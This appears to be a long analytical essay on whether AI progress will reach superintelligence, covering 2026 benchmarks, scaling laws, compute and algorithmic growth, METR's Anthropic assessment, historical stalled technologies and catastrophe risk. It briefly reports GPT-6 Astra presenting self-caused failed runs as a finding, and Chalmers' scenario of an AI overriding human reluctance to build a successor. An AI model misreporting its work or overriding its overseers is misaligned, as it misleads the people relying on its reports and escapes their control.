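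Many of the mistakes were errors of judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style. Models did better at coding and data analysis, where the task was clearly defined.

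In November, Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and again found that none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index. If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's model had gained about five points on the index since GPT-6 Astra but had not improved on Epoch's work tasks, while Anthropic's had improved a great deal on both.

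The result understates what AI can do. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes tasks once AI can do them, AI will keep failing the ones that remain. But an AI that can do an employee's work acceptably is still far below superintelligence.

Company records also suggest that tests overstate what AI can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks there than METR's chart implies. He adds that the length of tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on such charts predicted. METR needs tasks that a computer can grade, and real work is usually messier, so both sets of figures may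 be accurate for the tasks they cover.

The spread is even wider in physical work. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a November test in which nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. All nine got full marks for walking through a warehouse, but none put any laundry into a washing machine, and they placed only five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Superintelligence is usually defined by intellectual work alone, so a system could fail at these physical tasks and still qualify.

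One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* calls AI systems "jagged" because they match experts at many computer tasks but fall well behind people in parts of others. As predicted, machines have already surpassed people at chess and at proving stated conjectures, but not at planning experiments or judging which results matter. Superintelligence would require surpassing people at nearly all intellectual work.

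### What more computing power buys

Much of the case for expecting further progress rests on scaling laws, which relate a model's errors to the resources its developers use to train it. The physicist Jared Kaplan, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and his colleagues published the best-known ones in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They measured how badly language models predict the next piece of a text and found that this error falls as a power of the computing power used in training:

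error = k ÷ C^0.05

The error equals kC^(-0.05), where C is the computing power and k is a constant. Ten times as much computing power reduces the error by 11%. Each further 11% reduction takes another tenfold increase, so equal percentage gains require ever larger additions of computing power. Halving the error takes about a million (2^20) times as much computing power.

How long that takes depends on how fast computing power grows.

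| Yearly growth in computing power | Years to halve the error |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 6 |
| 4 times | 10 |
| 2.5 times | 15 |
| 1.5 times | 34 |

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord points out that scaling laws describe very poor returns, although people in the industry treat them as good news. AI still improved quickly because companies increased computing power so rapidly. If computing power grew by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage, each doubling of it would take twice as long as the one before and reduce the error by only 3.4%. Progress would continue, as the "any progress" argument requires, but it would soon be too slow for almost anyone to notice.

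A model's abilities can improve substantially even when its predictions improve only slightly. Being able to follow a proof may help a model predict only a few words in a long text, so learning to do it barely lowers the average error. The error also can't fall to zero, because nobody could predict every word another person will write. The simple formula leaves out this floor. A model could get close to it while still gaining valuable skills.

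Scaling laws don't show how much useful ability a given reduction in error brings. According to Genewein and colleagues, ability might grow in proportion to computing power, each equal gain might take exponentially more computing power, or the relationship might fall anywhere in between. They add that the laws have predicted results well over a limited range but that simple versions sometimes break down.

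### Chips, electricity, money and ideas

Developers can get more from a training run by buying more chips, using better chips or finding better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues give these growth rates, mostly for the past decade:

| What has grown | Yearly growth |
|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5 times |
| Spending on computing hardware | 2.5 times |
| Computing power of the largest training runs | 4 times |
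| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 to 6 times |

By one estimate, multiplying the growth in hardware, spending and algorithms gives roughly tenfold growth a year in effective computing power, which counts a more efficient algorithm as if it were extra chips. At that rate, effective computing power would grow ten-billion-fold in a decade.

New AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Bogaart and colleagues. They see some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Growth of 2.5-fold a year is still very fast, but if the largest training runs grew at that rate instead of fourfold, halving the prediction error would take 15 years instead of 10.

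AI's electricity use and spending can't grow at such rates for long. Epoch's September 2026 ranking put the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at 946 megawatts. If its power doubled every year, within twelve years it would need more than the world's electricity supply, which averages about 3,500 gigawatts. Annual spending that started at $250 billion and grew 2.5-fold a year would exceed the world's economic output in under seven years. Developers could also run short of good text to train on, though Genewein and colleagues think models may be able to learn from data they generate themselves by acting in simulations and in the real world.

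These limits matter less if most progress comes from better algorithms. In December 2026 Kaplan, by then Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had typically overestimated the number.

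Kaplan's account fits the higher estimates of algorithmic progress. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, algorithms contribute 44% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale, or 56% if they become six times as efficient. Kaplan may mean an even larger share, and Anthropic's private data are better than the public estimates.

If he is right, a shortage of chips or power would slow progress less than the scaling laws suggest. But Kaplan thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research, so a shortage could still slow the search for algorithms. Future discoveries are also harder to forecast than power station construction.

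AI would spread even if the best models stopped improving. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than it has for any other transformative technology. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the computing cost of a fixed task falls fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost slightly under $1,000 in ten years. Developers could then afford to run a very large number of copies of a model, which might together outperform people at some work.

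### Acceleration at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They had access to internal data, including test results for unreleased models, and conducted about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to extracts in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

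The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores on it grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause this. It guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting researchers rather than working alone.

Staff gave much higher estimates in informal polls, where some said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR considered this very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

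METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives some independent support. METR randomly assigned people to work with one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, which came out about four months later. Everyone had eight hours to speed up a program that gives an AI model extra training. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. But this was a small pilot with a single task, and AI does best on tasks like this one, where success can be measured exactly.

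The assessment has several weaknesses. The acceleration falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers, and other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in general ability. If progress was unusually slow in the earlier period, a return to normal would also look like acceleration.

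Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts this drawback. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he replied that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster too.

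METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work. A year is also very short for an argument about what will happen eventually. Still, progress normally slows as researchers get close to a limit, and at Anthropic it was getting faster.

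### Diminishing returns or a test that ran out

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that AI research shows diminishing returns. He reports that the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Over roughly the same years, annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. He concludes that progress depends on ever larger resources and that AI is not improving itself.

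The fall in MMLU gains doesn't show a slowdown, because scores can't exceed 100%. If models had started with 52% of their answers wrong and then made 31% fewer errors each year, they would have been improving at a constant rate. Yet they would have gained 16.1 points in the first year and 3.7 in the fifth, almost exactly the figures El Louadi gives. By then only 8% of their answers would have been wrong, so another 16-point gain would have been impossible at any level of spending.

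The spending figures are also too broad to show what MMLU points cost. They come from firms that track investment in AI companies generally, and much of that investment has nothing to do with improving scores on a test of general knowledge. El Louadi is right that resources grew enormously and can't keep growing this way forever. His conclusion that progress wasn't accelerating is out of date, since his data end in late 2025, about when METR's period of faster progress begins.

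AI systems now score at or near the maximum on many newer tests as well, so these tests can barely measure further progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking.

Replacing old tests with harder ones also makes scores difficult to compare over time. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* describes how the firm Artificial Analysis changed its index of AI models twice within about a week in September 2026. It dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test that models had nearly mastered, and added harder tests. Fable 5.1 fell from 66 points to 53 and GPT-6 Astra from 61 to 53, although neither model had changed. Comparing the old and new scores would wrongly suggest that both models had become less capable.

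If AI progress were really slowing, measures with no maximum score, such as Epoch's index or the length of tasks models can complete, would rise more slowly while developers were still increasing computing power and research as fast as before. Models would also take longer to go from very low to very high scores on new tests, but so far they haven't. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. By September, OpenAI reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. However, scores depend heavily on the test set-up. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, scored 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models but 70.3% with the standard one.

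If progress slowed because companies could no longer afford to add as many chips each year, the slowdown would be weak evidence of how far AI could eventually go. Progress that faded on many different measures while computing power and research kept growing would be a stronger sign of a ceiling. Researchers would still have to rule out that a new method could speed progress up again, as the change to reasoning models sped up the rise in Epoch's scores in late 2024.

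Trend data can show how fast AI has improved recently, but not that the pace will last. Genewein and colleagues expect even growth driven by AI systems doing AI research to level off eventually, but say nobody knows when. The top score on Epoch's index has risen by about 30 points since September 2024, but nobody knows whether a superintelligent system would score 200 or 2,000.

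## Evidence from history: technologies that stalled or were given up

Many technologies have stopped improving while civilization carried on, though Harris can imagine only a catastrophe stopping AI progress for good. Some reached a technical limit, some cost more than customers would pay, and people gave up others because they thought them dangerous or wrong. The argument about AI depends on whether such a halt could last forever.

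### Aircraft, processors and the AI winters

The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 50 km/h. In 1958 the Boeing 707 began carrying passengers across the Atlantic at about 900 km/h, and from 1976 to 2003 Concorde carried them at about 2,150 km/h. Airliners now fly at about the same speed as the 707. A comment on the LessWrong post *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* gives transport as an example of rapid progress followed by decades of "utter stagnation".

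Concorde showed that supersonic passenger flight was physically possible, but the industry later abandoned it. Concorde burned about as much fuel on a crossing as a jumbo jet carrying roughly four times as many passengers, and airlines found that most people preferred cheap tickets to short flights. The United States also banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise. Supersonic passenger flight could return, since President Trump ordered the US regulator in June 2025 to lift the ban.

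The clock speed of processors, the number of cycles a chip completes each second, also stalled. Intel's first microprocessor ran at 740 kilohertz in 1971, and its Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, about 5,000 times as fast. Twenty years later, Intel's fastest desktop chip reached 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts, whereas growth at the earlier rate would have taken it past 500 gigahertz.

Until about 2005, engineers could lower the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, so chips ran faster without getting much hotter. Then the transistors became so small that they leaked current even when switched off, and the voltage couldn't fall much further. Heat blocked higher clock speeds, but chip makers got more computing by putting many processors on one chip. Nvidia's H100 runs at about half the clock speed of that Pentium 4 and performs tens of thousands of times as many operations a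 second, though at lower precision. Using many processors works only for jobs whose parts can be done at the same time, such as training neural networks.

AI research has stalled twice, in "AI winters" that historians usually date to about 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. In 1966, after the US government had spent some $20 million on machine translation, an official committee found it slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators. A critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973 led Britain to end most of its funding for AI. In the 1980s companies bought expert systems (programs that applied rules collected from human specialists) and special computers to run them. The market for those computers, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed in 1987 when cheaper ordinary machines could do the same work.

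Funders gave up on machine translation for a while, but some researchers didn't. They eventually achieved it with neural networks, which most of the field had dropped around 1970. The breakthrough for neural networks came in 2012, when one trained on two graphics cards won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Two years earlier, Chalmers had written that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. He described the history of AI as a series of optimistic predictions followed by disappointment, and thought the failures should make people revise their beliefs, although he still thought AI would eventually be possible.

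The AI winters are good evidence that AI progress can stop for years, but not that it can stop permanently. However, AI recovered partly because the video game industry kept paying for better chips, so a stall that affected all of computing would be harder to escape.

### S-curves and the dispute between Modis and Kurzweil

An S-curve describes growth that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Rabbits in a fenced field are the standard example. Their numbers grow almost exponentially while grass is plentiful, and then more slowly as it runs short. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the growth rate is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth that remains:

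X(t) = M ÷ (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

X is the level at time t, M is the ceiling, t₀ is the time when growth is half complete, and α sets the steepness.

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), the physicist and forecaster Modis argues that everything that grows under competition, including technology, follows an S-curve. He calculates that an exponential is 15% above the matching S-curve when growth reaches 13% of its ceiling. A trend that has just begun to bend visibly therefore has about a sevenfold increase left.

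The remaining trends haven't bent yet and could be at any distance below their ceilings. Modis adds that a process can't have much effect on society until it has completed about 10% of its growth. Most of the argument depends on this rule, and computers contradict it. They already mattered a great deal to society in 1989, when Intel's newest processor had 1.2 million transistors. Under the rule, that number could have grown at most about tenfold, but the H100 has 80 billion, about 67,000 times as many.

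Modis also expected the number of transistors on a chip to rise less than eightfold from around 2012 before levelling off in the late 2020s. Nvidia's largest graphics chip had 7.1 billion transistors in 2012, and its H100 had eleven times as many ten years later. Doubling every two years would have meant a 32-fold increase, so Modis was right to expect a slowdown but put the ceiling too low.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) accepts that each method follows an S-curve, and predicts that Moore's law will end by 2019. He argues that a new method then takes over, so exponential growth continues across the successive curves. Computing had already moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. The computing speed a dollar could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and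 every year by the time he was writing.

Modis replies that a series of S-curves can itself level off. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four bursts over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. But both examples have an obvious maximum, because the number of stable elements is fixed and Italy has room for only so many useful lines. In an answer printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil says that physics allows computing to improve by a further factor of trillions. He is probably right that there is a lot of room, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the next method. His evidence that someone will is that people have found a new method four times before.

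Computing power per dollar has kept growing, but more slowly than Kurzweil expected. Genewein and colleagues put the recent rate at 1.5 times a year, which amounts to about 3,300-fold growth in twenty years. Doubling every year would give about a million-fold growth over the same period, so the slower rate counts against Kurzweil's dates.

In *The end of the internet rush*, Modis (2005) found that growth in internet use was slowing everywhere. At the time, 68% of Americans were online, and he put the American ceiling at 72%. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, compare this ceiling with actual use of about 92% and conclude that S-curves work badly as a general law of history. The World Bank's *Internet users for the United States* gives a higher figure of 94.7% for 2024.

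Modis's forecast was better than this makes it look. He expected about ten years of slow growth and then a new S-curve, and American internet use did stay between roughly 68% and 75% from 2005 to 2015 before climbing again. Kurzweil objects that any count of people must level off, and that the right measure is the amount of data sent per dollar. His objection is fair, but it makes his law harder to test, because he can dismiss any trend that flattens as the wrong measure. The forecast mainly shows that the same S-curve fits a ten-year pause as well as a permanent ceiling.

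Vinge, who popularized the idea of the singularity, also commented on Modis's chapter. He saw the critical question as how much computing and software superhuman intelligence requires, and whether progress will get that far. Neither side's curves show how much is required or whether progress will reach it.

Modis also argues, without relying on curve-fitting, that people will stop wanting more computing power, as they stopped wanting faster cars and thinner pocket calculators. Concorde fits this argument, but AI so far doesn't, because spending on AI hardware has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Demand could still fade if AI became good enough for everything its customers want while remaining well short of superintelligence.

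### Skills that disappear

Societies can also lose technologies. The best-known example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. About 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. They used perhaps two dozen kinds of tool, far fewer than people on the mainland. Their ancestors had made bone tools and eaten fish, but both disappear from the archaeological record by about 3,500 years ago.

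The anthropologist Joseph Henrich offered an explanation in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few people do better through luck or insight. A larger group has more of these lucky learners, and the next generation copies the best of them. The average skill changes in each generation by

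−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short and β is how much the copies vary. Skill declines if N is below e^(α/β − 0.577). For a fairly simple skill with α/β of 7, the group needs about 620 people to maintain it. For a harder one with a ratio of 9, it needs about 4,550. A population of 4,000 would keep the first skill and slowly get worse at the second.

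Critics accept that Tasmanians stopped making some things but doubt that population was the cause. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that hunter-gatherers' toolkits depend mainly on their environment, so simple tools may have been all that Tasmanians needed. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Krist Vaesen and colleagues, 2016) found the archaeological evidence for a link between population size and cultural complexity weak, and questioned whether people learn by copying the single best performer. Tasmanians may also have given up fish because other food was easier to get.

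If Henrich is right, a shrinking population could be worse for technology than the economists' growth equation implies. In that equation, having fewer researchers slows progress but never reverses it. AI programs are fairly safe from being lost, because computers copy them exactly. The skills needed to manufacture advanced chips are less safe, because much of that knowledge is unwritten and held only by specialists.

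Even a rich country can lose technical knowledge. By the 2000s the United States could no longer make Fogbank, a secret material used in some of its nuclear warheads, because officials had kept few records and nearly all the experts had left. The government's auditors reported in 2009 that the problem had cost $69 million and delayed work on the warheads by about a year. But the government wanted Fogbank back, and its engineers learned to make it again.

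### Technologies people decided against

Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and many governments soon banned the cloning of people. Nobody is known to have cloned a person, although researchers have come close. In 2013 they made cloned human embryos for stem-cell research, and in 2018 Chinese scientists announced the birth of two cloned monkeys.

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, collects such cases, which it calls "resisted technological temptations": technologies that people had strong reasons to pursue but held back from. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), its co-founder Katja Grace lists nuclear power, geoengineering and human cloning as examples. She argues that people restrain technology often enough that we shouldn't assume slowing AI is impossible.

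The record is mixed once one asks how long the restraint lasted:

| What people held back from | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Firearms in Japan | Early 1600s to 1850s | American warships arrived, and Japan rearmed |
| Some gene-splicing experiments | 1974 to 1975 | Scientists agreed on safety rules and resumed work |
| Biological weapons, under an international treaty | Since 1975 | The treaty still stands, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it |
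| Strep A bacteria in US vaccines | 1979 to 2006 | The regulator withdrew its rule |
| Human reproductive cloning | Since 1997 | The restraint still holds, as far as anyone knows |

Most of these were delays. The Japanese case lasted longest, though historians dispute how far the country gave up guns, and it ended when a better-armed rival arrived. Nuclear power falls between a delay and an abandonment. Its share of the world's electricity fell from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9%, partly because of public opposition, but the world still produces about as much nuclear electricity as it ever has. Modis thinks the opposition was a reaction to nuclear power growing too fast, and that environmentalists slowed it without stopping it.

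Human cloning is the best example of lasting restraint, but it is also the example least like AI. Hardly anyone would profit from cloning a person, while a company that gives up AI forgoes enormous profits. Other fertility treatments also meet most of the demand for cloning, and a failed attempt could produce a badly damaged child. Even in reproductive medicine, one scientist was able to break the restraint that most others had agreed on. In 2018 He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

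### The 2026 proposals to pace AI

Harris told his audience in 2016 that the train had left the station and there was "no brake to pull". But in the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) sets out his plan. Governments could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. If each generation of models takes a year to build, a 90-day wait would slow progress by about a fifth.

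A proposal by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman could matter more. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), they want developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Such a limit would only delay progress unless nobody could ever show that the safeguards were adequate, in which case it would become a ceiling that people had chosen.

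None of this is binding. Congress had passed none of the three main bills on frontier AI by early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). One of them, a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The proposals still weaken Harris's claim that only a catastrophe could make people stop, because they show that some of the people with most to gain from AI can imagine stopping short of superintelligence, though it is unclear whether they would.

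### Could people prevent superintelligence forever?

Chalmers considered a lack of will the most likely defeater. He thought it possible that most people would turn against building human-level AI as it drew closer, and that governments would use legal, financial or even military means to prevent it. But he doubted that prevention could succeed indefinitely. When he discussed the question at the US military academy at West Point, the cadets and staff agreed that their government wouldn't try to prevent it, because a foreign power might then build it first.

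Harris makes the same point by arguing that if a machine thinks a million times faster than people, a rival with a six-month lead is 500,000 years ahead. His argument exaggerates for the same reasons as his claim about 20,000 years of work in a week, but governments that believe something like it will find restraint very hard.

A restraint that has lasted for decades may still be unlikely to last for centuries. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that somebody breaks it. It then has a 74% chance of lasting 30 years, about as long as the restraint on human cloning has held. It has a 37% chance of lasting a century and a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. If the yearly chance is only 0.1%, the restraint has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. Thirty years without a breach are likely in both cases, so we can't tell from the history of cloning which figure is closer.

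AI is easier to police than cloning in one respect, because the most advanced systems need data centres that are visible from space. This advantage may not last, because inspectors would have to look for ever smaller machines as algorithms became more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, the low end of Genewein and colleagues' estimates, then in ten years a 16-kilowatt system could do the work of the 946-megawatt Colossus 2 data centre. But a world that seriously restricted AI would probably restrict research on algorithms too, which would slow these gains.

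Advanced machines might also prevent the development of superintelligence. Chalmers considers the reply that a single system determined to build a more intelligent successor could overcome everyone else's reluctance. He thinks this may be correct if that system is the first to surpass humans. If others come before it, they may be able to control it and prevent superintelligence.

### Hand-picked cases and short histories

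Almost anyone can find a historical trend that supports their view, such as the speed of airliners for sceptics or the price of computing for optimists. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams, who had studied the growth in coal production, predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, according to Fisher and Severini. A fair test would use a list of technologies drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out, and would define progress for each one in advance.

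Modis collected 302 milestones in the history of the universe from timelines by specialists. Kurzweil used these data for a central graph in his book. When Modis fitted an exponential to them, it predicted a new milestone every six days by 2022. An S-curve fitted slightly better and put the next milestone in 2033. Modis admits that one of the timelines consisted of his own guesses, and suggests that milestones may seem to crowd towards the present only because people remember recent events better.

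History is also too short to show whether a stalled technology will stay stalled forever. Industrial society is about 250 years old, so no industrial technology has been abandoned for longer than that. Older cases show that a long gap need not be permanent. Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, a geared astronomical calculator, about 2,100 years ago, and the next known devices of similar complexity are the clocks of fourteenth-century Europe. Even a stall of a hundred years is therefore weak evidence about whether progress will ever resume.

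The political scientists Fisher and Severini conclude that the dispute over AI's future depends more on views of history than on technical facts. They say people disagree about whether non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether innovation will outpace the obstacles to it. They don't think science can settle any of these questions. They also say that anyone who expects human-level AI soon must assume that technology will keep growing exponentially.

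No curve from the past can prove what comes next, but technical facts can help predict it. Engineers know why clock speeds stopped rising, and this tells them much more about future chips than the shape of the curve does. The "any progress" argument takes from history the assumption that every stall eventually ends, which is at least as hard to establish as exponential growth.

Fisher and Severini are more persuasive about the effects of believing that advanced AI is inevitable. Companies and governments that believe this have a strong reason to build it before their rivals do. If it does become inevitable, they write, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed that it was.

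## Evidence on catastrophe and collapse

The slower AI progress is, the more years there are in which a catastrophe could permanently end technological civilization. Suppose the hazard rate, the chance of such a catastrophe in a given year if none has happened yet, is 0.1%. Civilization then has a 95% chance of surviving long enough to reach superintelligence if it is 50 years away, 61% if it is 500 years away, 0.7% if it is 5,000 years away, and about 2 × 10⁻²² if it is 50,000 years away.

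The disasters Harris lists probably have only a remote chance of interrupting AI progress within 50 years, but even a small yearly risk can make an interruption likely over 5,000 years.

### The same reasoning applied to disaster

If any rate of progress above zero is enough to produce superhuman systems given unlimited time, then any constant yearly risk of catastrophe above zero is also enough to make catastrophe certain. *Survival Strategies* (2008) points out that something with a fixed yearly chance of survival below 100% has zero chance of surviving forever. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening within 693 years and a 99% chance within about 4,600.

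People who accept this reasoning for AI should therefore accept it for catastrophe too. Both conclusions can be true, because machines could become superintelligent before the catastrophe. But this reasoning can't be used to determine which comes first, because that depends on the rates. If superintelligence had a constant 2% chance of arriving each year and the catastrophe a 0.1% chance, superintelligence would have a 95% chance of coming first. If the annual chance of superintelligence were only 0.02%, that probability would fall to 17%.

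Civilization can avoid the catastrophe forever only if the annual risk falls fast enough that its sum over all future years is finite. In an example from *Survival Strategies*, each year's risk is 60% of the previous year's, and the total equals 2.5 years of risk at the starting level. A slower decline can also be enough. If the risk starts at 0.1% and shrinks by 1% a year, the total equals 100 years of risk at the starting level, which gives civilization about a 90% chance of lasting forever.

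The mathematics is the same as for shrinking gains in AI. If the risk of a catastrophe in year n is 0.1% divided by n, the yearly risks add up to infinity and the catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. But the chance that it has happened reaches 50% only after about 10³⁰¹ years, so the certainty has no practical importance.

### Could the risk fall?

Bostrom describes an argument that humanity is passing through a critical phase, after which its life expectancy could become extremely long. One reason is that a superintelligent system could plan for dangers better than people can. This reason does not support the "any progress" argument, which depends on civilization surviving until such a system exists. Another reason is that people may develop most of the possible revolutionary technologies within a few centuries, and any that were bound to cause a disaster would have done so by then.

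He also mentions settlements in space. *Survival Strategies* shows that adding one independent copy per period is enough for a chance of lasting forever. Suppose each settlement has a 10% chance of dying out in a century, and survivors replace the lost settlements and add one more every century. Starting from a single settlement, civilization has an 89% chance of never dying out. This result assumes that settlements fail independently, but a war could destroy several at once.

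Anyone who thinks the present existential risk is high and still expects a long future has to believe that the risk will fall. At a constant risk of one in six per century, civilization would have a 16% chance of lasting a thousand years. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) argues that high estimates of risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it, because if the risk never falls, people who escape one disaster will probably soon meet another.

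New technology can also reduce risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner and Trammell, 2024) argues that faster development may raise the hazard rate in the short run but usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, partly because civilization spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. Growing wealth also makes people willing to give up more consumption for safety. A later version of the paper (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) finds that if a risky technology already exists, the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

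Suppose nuclear weapons have a 0.1% chance of ending civilization each year until somebody develops a reliable defence. If that takes 100 years, civilization has a 90% chance of surviving. If progress is half as fast, it takes 200 years, and the chance falls to 82%. Slower progress doesn't add risk in this way when the danger comes from making a discovery rather than from the years that follow it. An experiment with a 5% chance of destroying the world is equally dangerous in any year, unless a delay gives people time to make it safer.

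### Natural disasters

The best evidence about natural disasters is how long humans have survived them. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, calculated what yearly risk of natural extinction is compatible with humans having survived 200,000 years. At a constant risk of 1 in 14,000, a species has about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 the chance is 10%, so the true risk is probably below that too. The genus *Homo* is about 2 million years old, and the same 10% threshold gives it a yearly risk below 1 in 870,000.

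One objection is that only survivors can make this calculation, which could bias the result. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if the risk were high, most species that survived long enough to study their own fossils would have developed science unusually quickly. They would therefore find a much shorter history than humans do. In the simplest model, correcting for this bias changes the limits by less than a factor of two.

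The reply fails if developing science always takes almost exactly 200,000 years, because every species able to ask the question would then have a history that long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe, so the timing of such advances seems to vary widely. Their limits also fit the fossil record of other mammals, for which the highest estimated extinction rate is about 1 in 560,000 per year.

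The method covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen, which excludes nuclear weapons. It also measures extinction, not collapse. Communities in South Africa thrived before and after the most severe volcanic eruption of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago. But they were hunter-gatherers, so this is no evidence that chip factories and the farms feeding eight billion people would survive a similar eruption.

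### Man-made disasters

No comparable record exists for man-made dangers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate how large they might be with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. Assuming that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their most cautious limit for natural risk.

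In his book *The Precipice* (2020), Ord surveyed the whole range of dangers, and his best guess was a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction, a collapse from which civilization never recovers or a permanent dystopia.

The largest part of Ord's total is a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's. It has to be left out here because it presupposes powerful AI, and a superintelligent system that destroyed civilization would have proved the "any progress" argument right. Leaving out the whole share probably excludes slightly too much, since a weaker system could also cause a catastrophe. Ord warns, for example, that language models could help people make biological weapons.

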